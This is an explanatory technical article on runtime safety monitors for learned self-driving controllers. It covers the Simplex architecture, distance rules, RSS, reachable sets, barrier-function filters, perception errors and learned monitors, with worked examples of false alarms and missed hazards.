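# Runtime safety monitors for learned driving controllers and their false-positive rates

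## What a runtime safety monitor does in a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle converts sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands several times a second. In a growing number of designs, a neural network handles most of this conversion, and developers train it on data and simulated trips instead of writing out rules. This learned component is the *controller*. Its input may be raw camera images or a processed list of nearby objects. A *runtime safety monitor* is a separate component that checks, while the vehicle drives, whether the controller's action or the vehicle's situation is unsafe. If so, the monitor raises an alarm and an *intervention* follows, in which the vehicle brakes, a simpler controller takes over, or a safer action replaces the proposed one. The simpler controller or fixed manoeuvre that takes over is the *fallback*, which is often just emergency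 braking.

The arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, is older than learned driving. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its parts as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Aviation uses a similar design. According to Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

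Carmakers and robotaxi firms now describe similar arrangements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories, or planned paths, from its driving model. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani writes that the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end driving network with a parallel classical safety system. Both accounts come from the vendors, and neither gives a false-positive rate.

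An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving commands without separate modules for perception and planning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. It also reports Waymo's claim, which suits the company commercially, that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli attached a monitor to an end-to-end controller in a driving simulator. The monitor could react only to hazardous actions, because the controller had no internal modules where it might have caught errors earlier.

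### One control cycle

Nesti and colleagues built a small wheeled rover that drives itself down a laboratory corridor about two metres wide. Its control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds because its LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) delivers about ten scans a second.

A scan contains up to 300,000 points. Software discards every point above half a metre, the height of the rover, and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. The controller, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, receives these distances and returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The monitor compares the same distances with three safety zones. If no obstacle lies within any zone, the controller's command goes to the motors unchanged. If an obstacle is in the first zone, the fallback caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, and in the second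 at 1 metre per second. If an obstacle is in the third zone, the fallback stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the controller can drive again. The process repeats with each scan.

The network and the monitor run on the same circuit board but in isolated virtual machines, so a fault or cyberattack on the network's side should leave the monitor intact. A timer limits how long the monitor's side waits for the network's output. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle.

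They also made a compromise that recurs in every system of this kind, setting the side zones narrower than the front one because more cautious zones would have caused many needless stops in such a tight corridor. The narrower zones were acceptable because the network's own output never exceeds 1 metre per second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in one 100-millisecond cycle and needs far more distance than that to stop, so its monitor has to calculate some way ahead.

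### Why add a separate monitor

Proving that the controller itself is safe requires a specification, a precise statement of what the software should output for each input, and nobody has one for a driving network. Chow and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write down compactly which pixel patterns are a pedestrian. They add that even with a specification, deep networks are hard for automated proof tools to handle because of their size and non-linear functions.

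Testing on the road runs into a different obstacle, which is that fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how rare in 2016. Let *R* be the probability that a vehicle drives one mile without a failure. The probability of *n* miles in a row without a failure is then *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, and a tester who wants confidence *C* that the vehicle is at least that reliable needs

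*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

failure-free miles. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that benchmark and 95% confidence, *n* comes to 275 million miles without a single death. To show that a vehicle's fatality rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles.

The argument is somewhat weaker now than it was when Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and was adding more than 4 million a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). That is ample mileage for measuring injury crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer of them than human drivers had in the same areas, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside analysis of about 50 million driverless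 miles, found a similar 81%.

The mileage so far provides limited evidence about deaths. Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries does not count fatal crashes separately, and 275 million miles is the threshold for only the least demanding of Kalra and Paddock's tests (though a vehicle far better than human drivers would need fewer miles than one 20% better). The fleet also drives only on pre-mapped urban roads, a limitation that analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026). The vehicles drove these miles with the validation layer switched on, so the results cannot show how safe the learned controller would be alone. The results also may not hold for the next version of the software because, as Terrosi and colleagues observe, developers retrain such controllers often and no document records what the retraining changed.

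*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines prior evidence of safety with the safe driving observed so far and is meant to avoid overstating safety. A well-examined monitor could be a source of such prior evidence, which is an argument for making it a separate component. If the monitor can prevent a crash whatever the controller does, safety depends on the monitor, the sensors and the brakes, which computer scientists would call a small trusted base. A small base matters because proof takes so much work. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody will write such a proof for an entire driving system, but it is conceivable for a compact braking rule.

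A vehicle's crash rate equals the rate at which its controller gets into hazards, multiplied by the share of them that the monitor fails to resolve. If the controller allows one hazard every 100,000 miles and the monitor prevents 99 crashes out of 100, the vehicle crashes once in 10 million miles. Estimating the two factors separately seems to need much less driving than measuring the crash rate directly. Terrosi and colleagues set out this reasoning and call it illusory, because the monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the controller produces and can fall as the controller improves.

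Chow and colleagues make the more basic objection that a small checker may not be able to do the job at all. They want a monitor to be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *honest* (it intervenes only when necessary) and *sound* (it keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three. In their example, a simple monitor brakes whenever a certain share of LiDAR points shows something close ahead. If the threshold is 10%, it misses a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the motorcycle makes the monitor liable to brake for snowflakes on an empty road. Telling the two apart requires perception software, and a monitor that includes it is no longer small. They propose making the controller gather the sensor evidence that its action is safe, which leaves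 the monitor only the easier task of checking that evidence.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI-based validation layer that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. The argument that a checker can be trusted because it is small enough to prove correct does not apply to such a layer. The remaining argument is that it provides a second, independent check, but Chow and colleagues think this sort of diversity justifies less confidence than people often assume.

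### The four outcomes of a cycle

Each monitoring cycle ends in one of four ways, however the monitor is built. Terrosi and colleagues distinguish them by whether the controller's action would have led to a crash and how the monitor responded. A car in town approaching a delivery van that has stopped in its lane can illustrate all four.

In *safe driving*, the controller slows down in good time and the monitor stays silent. This should describe nearly every cycle.

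A *false alarm* is an intervention that wasn't necessary. For example, the controller has already begun to steer around a van with room to spare, but the monitor projects the car's path straight ahead and brakes hard.

A prevented crash looks much the same to a passenger. In this case, low sun has washed out the camera image, and the controller doesn't slow down. The monitor detects the van with LiDAR, and the car stops before reaching it.

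An *unprevented crash* can happen in two ways. The monitor may not raise an alarm in time, which is a missed hazard, or it may raise the alarm and brake, but the car still slides into a van because the road is wet. The second case counts as a success in recall, the share of hazards that set off an alarm, but not in coverage, the share of crashes that the monitor prevents.

A false alarm can itself cause a crash if the car behind fails to stop. Terrosi and colleagues note that some autonomous vehicles have often suffered rear-end collisions after braking hard in road tests, though their own simulation leaves out such crashes. False alarms are also hard to distinguish from prevented crashes. Once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what the controller would have done next, so someone has to judge what would have happened. In a simulator, researchers can get around this by recording a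 trip without the monitor and replaying it with the monitor on.

### How the controller learns to drive

The rover's controller and the one in Terrosi and colleagues' simulator were both trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller tries actions and is scored on them. At each step the controller takes an *action*, such as a speed and a turning rate. The rule that assigns an action to each situation is its *policy*, and for a neural controller the network is the policy. After each action the training program computes a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip, though many algorithms count later rewards somewhat less than early ones. Starting points and traffic vary from trip to trip, so training adjusts the network a little at a time to raise the *expected return*, the average return a policy would earn over very many trips.

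A controller trained on a reward learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, including behaviour its designers did not intend, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. The rover's reward at each step was the distance it had moved towards the goal, minus 1, with 300 added for reaching the end of the corridor and 100 subtracted for a collision, which also ended the trip. If distance is measured in metres and the rewards are simply added up, a rover that covers a 20-metre course at 1 metre per second needs 200 steps and scores 20 − 200 + 300 = 120. One that hits a wall after 5 metres and 50 steps scores 5 − 50 − 100 = −145. One that stands still for the full 1,000 steps allowed scores −1,000, far worse than crashing, though discounting later rewards narrows the gap. Nesti and colleagues included the −1 to keep the rover from standing still to avoid collisions, and they say they did not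 tune the reward for the best driving.

To find better actions, the controller has to try some that it does not currently rate best, for instance when the training program adds random noise to its steering. This *exploration* sometimes ends in crashes, which is a good reason to do it in a simulator, as Waymo does. A monitor can also limit the damage. Nesti and colleagues list being able to train a neural controller directly on the physical machine as one benefit of their architecture.

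*Imitation learning* trains the controller on recordings of human driving instead of using a reward. The training program adjusts the network until its action in each recorded situation is close to the human's. This requires no risky exploration, but the controller learns little about situations that the recorded drivers never got into.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, which interrupts a safe manoeuvre, or miss a hazard, which lets a dangerous one continue. Evaluating a monitor requires knowing how often it makes each error and what the consequences are. If the monitor is active while the controller is learning, both errors can also alter the experience from which the controller forms its policy.

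## How a monitor calculates whether an action is safe

Some monitors learn to recognise danger from data, but the longest-established kind calculates it from measurements such as distance and speed. The calculation always includes factors that nobody can measure in the moment, such as how hard the car could brake on this stretch of road or what the driver ahead is about to do, so engineers have to assume values for them. The monitor raises false alarms when these values are more pessimistic than the real ones and misses hazards when they are more optimistic.

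### Stopping distance and time to collision

A car heading for a stationary obstacle keeps its speed for a moment before the brakes take hold, and then needs further distance to stop. If *v* is its speed, *ρ* the reaction time (sensing, computing and building up brake pressure) and *b* the braking rate, the distance it needs is

*d* = *vρ* + *v*² / (2*b*)

The monitor measures the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle, and raises an alarm when the gap is smaller than *d*. For example, a car might be travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a delivery van stopped 30 metres ahead. A car brakes at roughly 8 m/s² in an emergency stop on dry asphalt, and assuming 4 m/s² instead allows for a slippery surface.

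| Assumed reaction time | Assumed braking rate | Distance needed | Verdict at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 19.0 m | no alarm |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 25.9 m | no alarm |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 31.1 m | alarm |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 38.0 m | alarm |

If the road is dry and the system reacts in half a second, the car still has 11 metres to spare, so an alarm at this point is a false positive. If the road is slippery but the engineers assumed it was dry, the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until the gap has shrunk to 19 metres. The car then brakes as hard as the surface allows but still hits the van at about 35 km/h.

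Many emergency braking systems use *time to collision* instead, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the system brakes once the estimated time to the nearest obstacle ahead drops below a fixed threshold. For the van, the time is 30 / 13.9, or about 2.2 seconds.

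A fixed threshold in seconds cannot suit every speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car needs *ρ* + *v*/(2*b*) seconds of warning. With the dry-road values, that is 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h. A threshold of 1.4 seconds triggers braking too late on a motorway, while one of 2.2 seconds triggers it about 12 metres too early in town. Time to collision also fails when two cars travel at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so the time is infinite, even if the cars are three metres apart on a motorway and the rear one could not avoid a collision if the front one braked.

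Both rules cover only the area straight ahead, so a car already steering around the van triggers them unless the monitor also checks the car's intended path.

### Allowing for what other drivers might do

To deal with moving traffic, a monitor needs assumptions about how other people will drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They start from the observation that no car can be safe against everything. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it. The law deals with this by requiring drivers to take reasonable care, which RSS expresses as minimum distances.

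For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case that RSS allows for goes as follows. The front car suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, *B*. For the length of its reaction time the rear car doesn't notice and even accelerates, at up to *a*. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. If the rear car starts at speed *v* and the front one at speed *w*, the rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than

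*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

or larger than zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. With the front car at a standstill and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the stopping distance above.

Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h and the engineers choose *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 24.9 metres. If they assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum falls to 15.0 metres, so a 20-metre gap is unsafe under the first assumption but safe under the second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss the case where *B* is infinite, so that the monitor treats every moving car as if it were standing still. This raises the minimum gap in the example to 36.9 metres.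 They reject this choice because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make the *proper response* defined by RSS. During the reaction time it may drive in any way that stays within the limit *a*, but then it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. A short proof shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. Before any collision there must be a first moment when the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment, by the definition of *d*, there is just enough room for the proper response to work. The car therefore either gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

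A monitor can run this test separately for each nearby car. Each test gives an upper limit on acceleration, and the monitor applies the lowest. This takes little computation, but it works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, the limits from two nearby cars could conflict.

Cars that drive towards each other in one lane need much more room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats this case separately because both cars share responsibility for avoiding a crash. The safe distance has to cover how far both cars travel while reacting and braking. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², it comes to 74 metres.

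RSS misses a hazard when someone behaves worse than its assumptions allow, such as when the car ahead hits a lorry and stops far more abruptly than *B*. It also raises false alarms, because most drivers ahead are not about to brake as hard as they can. Suppose a car doing 60 km/h cuts in 15 metres ahead of one doing 50 km/h. The gap is already growing, but RSS requires at least 19.6 metres, so the rear car must still brake after half a second.

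*Reachable sets* account for all permitted motions instead of one worst case. A reachable set contains every position that a vehicle could occupy at a given time while moving within stated limits. A monitor calculates this set for each road user at each moment up to some horizon, and raises an alarm if the car's planned position overlaps one of the sets. The sets grow quickly with time. A car doing 50 km/h that may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could be anywhere on a 5.5-metre stretch after one second, and on a 43-metre stretch after three.

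The sets of positions that other road users could reach also grow sideways, because a pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road and an oncoming driver could cross the centre line. If the sets include these motions, the monitor raises alarms on almost every street, nearly always for a motion that never happens. If engineers exclude them, for example by assuming that drivers keep to their lanes, the monitor gives no warning of a driver who leaves their lane.

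The calculation itself adds false alarms. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) computed reachable sets for the controlled car to check whether its next action could take it off the track. Nobody can compute the exact set for realistic vehicle models, so the software computes a larger one that provably contains it. The monitor may therefore raise an alarm about a position the car could not reach. The software also has to limit how far ahead it looks, so it misses hazards beyond that horizon.

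### Testing whether the fallback would still work

In the simplex architecture, the monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still stop the car safely if the controller's next action turned out badly. In the *backup test*, the monitor simulates the proposed action for one control cycle, followed by the fallback until the car has stopped. It accepts the action only if the car stays clear of obstacles throughout. An accepted action thus leaves a working fallback for the next cycle, when the monitor runs the test again. If the test fails, the monitor blocks the action and the car carries out the fallback that passed one cycle earlier.

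Suppose the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² without delay and a cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, 14.0 metres from the van. The controller proposes to hold the car's speed, which would bring it to 12.6 metres from the van by the end of the cycle. Braking from there takes 12.1 metres, so the monitor accepts the action. In the next cycle the controller proposes the same action, but this would leave only 11.2 metres. The monitor rejects it, and the fallback brakes at once, stopping the car half a metre from the van.

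The backup test intervenes at the last moment when the fallback still works, which keeps false alarms low but leaves almost no margin. If the brakes had managed only 7.5 m/s², the car would have hit the van at about 7 km/h. Engineers who want more margin have to simulate weaker brakes or a larger van, which brings back some of the false alarms.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this check using a *recoverable region*, the largest set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves while the fallback drives. For a rover whose fallback is full braking, the region consists of all states in which the braking distance *v*²/(2*b*) is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor should accept an action if the vehicle will still be in the region one time step later. The paper lists three ways to check this.

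- Engineers can shrink the region in advance by the most that the state could change in one step, and switch to the fallback whenever the vehicle is outside the smaller region. This is quick but takes no account of the proposed action. A car 13 metres from the van would trigger a switch even if its controller were already braking at full strength.
- The monitor can simulate the action for one step with a model of the vehicle. This requires a model that predicts a single outcome.
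- If several outcomes are possible, the monitor can compute all states reachable within one step and check that none lies outside the region.

All of these require knowing the recoverable region. Engineers can calculate it before the vehicle drives, so the monitor has to do little more than a lookup. Nesti and colleagues did this for a laboratory pendulum, the other machine they tested their architecture on. They used a method from control theory to find a region from which the fallback is certain to restore balance. The method always returns only part of the true region, such as the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The monitor switches needlessly in the rest of the true region, but it never switches too late as long as the model is right.

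They could not do the same for their rover because they found it difficult to write equations that describe every unsafe situation it might meet, so they set distance zones by hand. A public road is harder still, since the region would have to cover every arrangement of other vehicles, junctions and parked vans.

The monitor can instead simulate online, from the current state and with the obstacles that the sensors currently report. Designers then don't have to foresee every scene, but the processor has to finish within each cycle, and Nesti and colleagues warn that computing reachable states may require more memory and processing than a real-time system has. Simulating a single future takes less computation, but it does not cover the case where the van's door opens.

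Lin and colleagues compared a precomputed check with an online one in a simulator for small racing cars. A neural network trained to imitate a conventional steering controller drove the car between waypoints. For the precomputed check, they used a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to derive conditions under which the car can reach its next waypoint at a permitted speed. At run time, the monitor only had to plug the current values into these conditions. For the online check, the monitor computed reachable sets over a short horizon and tested whether they touched the track boundary or an obstacle.

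On an L-shaped track, the network drove well and stayed near the centre line. The precomputed check still raised alarms at several points, while the online check raised none. Lin and colleagues traced the alarms to the proof's simple vehicle model, which leaves out wheel slip, counter-steering and the correction of oversteer. A more accurate model would have removed some of the alarms but made the proof harder.

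They let the fallback intervene only when the online check failed. If only the precomputed check failed, the car drove on and the software stored a state from which it could recover later. On two other tracks, with curves that were not in the network's training data, the unprotected car ran off the road and the protected one stayed on it. Alarms fell partly because the monitor no longer guarantees that a car in the intermediate zone will reach its waypoint. They do not report how often either check raised a false alarm.

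A false alarm affects the drive until the learned controller regains control. In the original simplex design it never does, so one false alarm keeps it off for the rest of the trip. Phan and colleagues' design returns control once a simulation of the next few steps shows that the learned controller would not trigger the monitor again, or once the vehicle is far enough inside the recoverable region. Both conditions are stricter than the absence of an alarm, because returning control as soon as the alarm stops might make the vehicle switch back and forth between controllers.

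### Correcting the action instead of switching

Switching to emergency braking is a drastic answer to an action that may have been only slightly wrong. A safety filter can instead look for the safe action closest to the one that the controller proposed. One common way to define the safe actions is a *barrier function*, which assigns a number *h* to each state of the vehicle. The number is zero or positive in a region that contains only safe states, and negative outside it. The filter permits an action only if it satisfies

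rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

where *k* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. While *h* is large it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative, and a vehicle that starts in the safe region stays there.

For the car and the van, a simple choice is the gap minus the braking distance, *h* = *g* − *v*²/(2*b*). Working out the rate of change turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration *u* that the controller may request:

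*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

At 50 km/h with *b* = 8 m/s² and *k* = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is +2.3 m/s² when the van is 30 metres away and zero at 26 metres. At 20 metres it is −3.4 m/s², so the filter brakes moderately if the controller proposes to hold its speed, but does not change the action if the controller is already braking harder than that.

The constant *k* has much the same effect as a threshold. With *k* = 2, the car may hold its speed until the van is 19 metres away, but it then brakes harder. A low value produces early, gentle and often unnecessary corrections. With a high value, safety depends more on the brakes performing as expected.

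*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter of this kind that corrects steering. Its barrier function depends on the car's distance from an obstacle and the direction the car is pointing. In one example, the car may come as close as 4 metres to the obstacle's centre while heading away from it, but must stay at least 7.7 metres away while heading straight at it. For each direction, the filter has an interval of safe steering angles. It leaves a proposed angle unchanged if it falls inside the interval and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

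In the CARLA driving simulator, the filter reduced a learned controller's collisions with single pedestrians by 99.4% to 100%. The proof covers only one stationary obstacle and a simplified car whose steering angle changes instantly. The mathematics also guarantees in advance that certain parameter values will work, but Ferlez and colleagues call these values "impractically conservative" and wrote a separate program to verify less cautious ones.

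Finding a barrier function for a more realistic vehicle takes considerable manual effort and restrictive assumptions, according to *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an alternative called a *predictive safety filter*, which works without a barrier function. In each cycle, the filter searches for a short sequence of actions in which every action is within the vehicle's limits, every predicted state is safe, and the last state lies in a set where the vehicle can remain safe from then on. It picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the controller's proposal, and applies only that action.

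This resembles the backup test, except that the filter computes a new fallback each time. The filter can therefore accept some actions that a brake-only test would reject, for example when the car is too close to stop but can still steer around the van. However, the processor has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and the time this takes is hard to predict. The filter also needs an accurate model of the vehicle.

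Another option is to accept an incomplete proof, which leaves some uncertainty about the barrier itself. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) trained a neural network to act as a barrier function for one path-following controller, then checked mathematically how much of the boundary met the barrier condition. The condition held on 99% of the boundary for a simple vehicle model, 86% for a model with sideways slip, and 91% in the racing simulator TORCS. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) deals with uncertainty about the vehicle's current state, which is discussed below.

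The remainder marks places where the car might leave the safe region. Qin and colleagues propose a monitor that calls a human driver only when the car could reach one of these places within a set time. This should produce fewer alarms than warning along the whole boundary. The percentages apply only to the controller they analysed, so a retrained controller would need a new analysis.

### The conditions attached to a guarantee

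Several of these methods come with a proof that the vehicle will not enter an unsafe state. Each proof depends on assumptions, and it does not apply on a road where one of them fails. RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*. Phan and colleagues assume that the controller and the fallback know the full state of the system, and add that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error. Lin and colleagues assume that their vehicle model is accurate to within a stated tolerance.

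Engineers can make a guarantee hold on more roads by making its assumptions more pessimistic, but this usually causes more false alarms. In the van example, a guarantee for dry roads requires 19 metres, and one that also covers slippery roads requires 31. With the second guarantee, every alarm on a dry day at a distance between 19 and 31 metres is false.

Better information can reduce false positives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads, which helps if the car can detect the road surface. A monitor can also compare the vehicle's observed motion with the model's prediction and report a mismatch. Lin and colleagues mention such a check in the verification tool they used, but left it out of their experiments.

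### How perception errors reach the verdict

The calculations above assume that distances and speeds are known exactly, but a real monitor measures them with cameras, radar or LiDAR, and any measurement error directly affects its verdict. Suppose the monitor should raise an alarm when the van is 19 metres away, but the sensors overestimate distances by 20%. The alarm then comes when the van is actually 15.8 metres away, and the car hits it at about 26 km/h even though the road is dry and the brakes work. If the sensors underestimate distances by 20%, the alarm comes almost 5 metres too early.

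Ganiuly and colleagues simulated such errors for a rule-based emergency braking system. They briefly removed a real vehicle from the object list, inserted vehicles that did not exist, and shifted measured distances. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list, the system braked late and the car sometimes crashed, partly because the system treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object. Phantom vehicles mostly caused needless emergency braking. The reported numbers are inconsistent, because the system braked in undisturbed runs even though the time to collision reportedly never reached the threshold. Only the direction of the effects is therefore usable.

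One tested remedy was to brake only after an object has persisted for a short time. This prevents braking for brief phantom detections, but it also delays braking for a real pedestrian who has just appeared.

If engineers know the maximum measurement error, they can carry it through the calculation. Lan and colleagues did this for a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. Their software uses the known limits of the sensor noise to calculate a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, such as speed or distance. If the whole interval lies within the safe range, the car is safe. If part of it lies outside, the verdict is undefined, because either the car is in danger or the interval is too wide. A monitor that raises an alarm in every undefined case will raise some false alarms, but one that stays silent will miss some hazards. Narrower intervals leave fewer undefined cases, so Lan and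 colleagues use extra computation to find the tightest bounds they can for the neural controller's output.

Bounds on noise do not help when the sensors miss an object altogether. If a pedestrian is absent from the object list, the monitor has no distance to check, and every test in this section returns "safe". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system failed once in about 30,000 hours and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain or low sun can degrade several sensors at once, which makes joint failures much more frequent. A monitor that brakes when either system reports an obstacle will also brake for false alarms from either one, while a monitor that waits for both to agree will miss any obstacle that either system misses.

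### What developers have disclosed about their own checks

Waymo and NVIDIA have each given reasons for placing separate checks around a learned planner. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, said in August 2026 that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car, unlike a chatbot, can't refresh and try again, according to Axios. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, says in the announcement of Halos, the company's safety system for those vehicles, that end-to-end systems rule out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part. The remaining option is to check the system's final output.

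In a December 2025 post, Waymo wrote that its driving model represents a scene partly as explicit objects and road elements, and that these make it possible to validate the model's output while the car is driving. A distance rule needs this kind of input because it cannot use a neural network's internal numbers. Waymo also wrote that the model that generates the trajectories generates signals for validating them. The post does not specify how far the onboard check relies on those signals. If the check does rely on them, one misperceived object could cause errors in both the planner and the check.

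NVIDIA's design, with its learned and classical systems side by side, looks more like the simplex architecture. A diagram in NVIDIA's Halos product brief shows the vehicle's controls receiving either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on its Alpamayo driving model "independent", which could mean separate code, separate sensors or both.

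Mobileye's 2017 paper gives the formulas for its rule but leaves the parameter values to regulators. Waymo's post contains no rule or threshold, and the NVIDIA diagram names the parts of the system without the condition that selects the fallback plan. An outsider couldn't work out whether one of these vehicles would brake for a van 30 metres ahead without knowing at least the reaction time and braking rate that its engineers assumed. Working out how often the vehicles brake unnecessarily would also require a record of the plans that the checks rejected and of what would have happened without the checks.

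## Monitors that learn to predict danger

The monitors described so far apply a formula for danger to a list of objects, which doesn't capture every danger. A camera-based controller may run off the road on a wet bend with no other vehicle in sight, while every obstacle-distance check passes. Several small errors can also combine to cause a crash. For example, the perception software places an oncoming car slightly too far away, the prediction software then forecasts that the car will give way, and the planner pulls out in front of it.

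Another difficulty is that the controller may be a black box, so the people monitoring it can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. They can still record many trips, note which ones ended badly, and train a second model to recognise the signs. Such a monitor comes with no proof that the vehicle stays safe, so its developers have to test it, and the results depend on the trips they used.

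### From recorded trips to an alarm

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In its driving example, a simulated car on a three-lane motorway can move left, move right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. A trip lasts 30 time steps unless a collision ends it earlier.

The monitor's only input is five numbers from the controller. At each step, the controller calculates a *Q-value* for each of its five actions, which is its estimate of the future reward if it takes that action now.

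To train the monitor, the researchers let the finished controller drive 4,000 trips and labelled the 222 that ended in a collision as unsafe. They divided every Q-value by 0.2, rounded up, and grouped situations with the same five results, which reduced 115,730 situations to 136 groups. They recorded each trip as a row of 136 ones and zeros showing which groups the car had passed through. They then used these rows to train a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the car has been in group 17, to estimate how likely the trip is to end in a collision. The monitor's score is the average of these estimates.

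During a new trip, the monitor updates the row and recalculates the score at every step. In one trip, the controller moved to the right-hand lane and sped up, and a slower car appeared ahead. The score began to rise at step 12 and passed the 50% threshold at step 14. The controller kept closing in on the car, and the trip ended in a collision.

The trees often disagree, and the monitor can take this into account. If *m* trees give estimates with a standard deviation of *σ*, the 95% confidence interval around the score is

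score ± 1.96*σ* / √*m*

With 100 trees, a score of 45% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval is about 39% to 51%. A cautious rule raises an alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50%, as it does here. A middle rule raises one when the score itself reaches 50%, and a strict rule only when the bottom of the interval does. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the rules on 1,000 new runs each of the motorway task and two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

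| Alarm rule | Pole: steps of warning / false alarms | Valley: steps of warning / false alarms | Motorway: steps of warning / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of interval | 104.5 / 11 | 74.2 / 2 | 3.1 / 46 |
| Score | 96.5 / 2 | 62.7 / 1 | 2.9 / 40 |
| Bottom of interval | 83.4 / 0 | 50.8 / 1 | 3.0 / 38 |

For the pole, the cautious rule gives 21 more steps of warning on average than the strict one, but it raises 11 false alarms, while the strict rule raises none. On the motorway, the choice of rule hardly changes the warning time. The monitor predicted every violation in the two simpler exercises but only 40 of the 59 motorway collisions, and sometimes only one step ahead. The researchers call the predictions early because about 45% of the trip still remained on average, but an engineer can't tell from that percentage whether the car could still have stopped.

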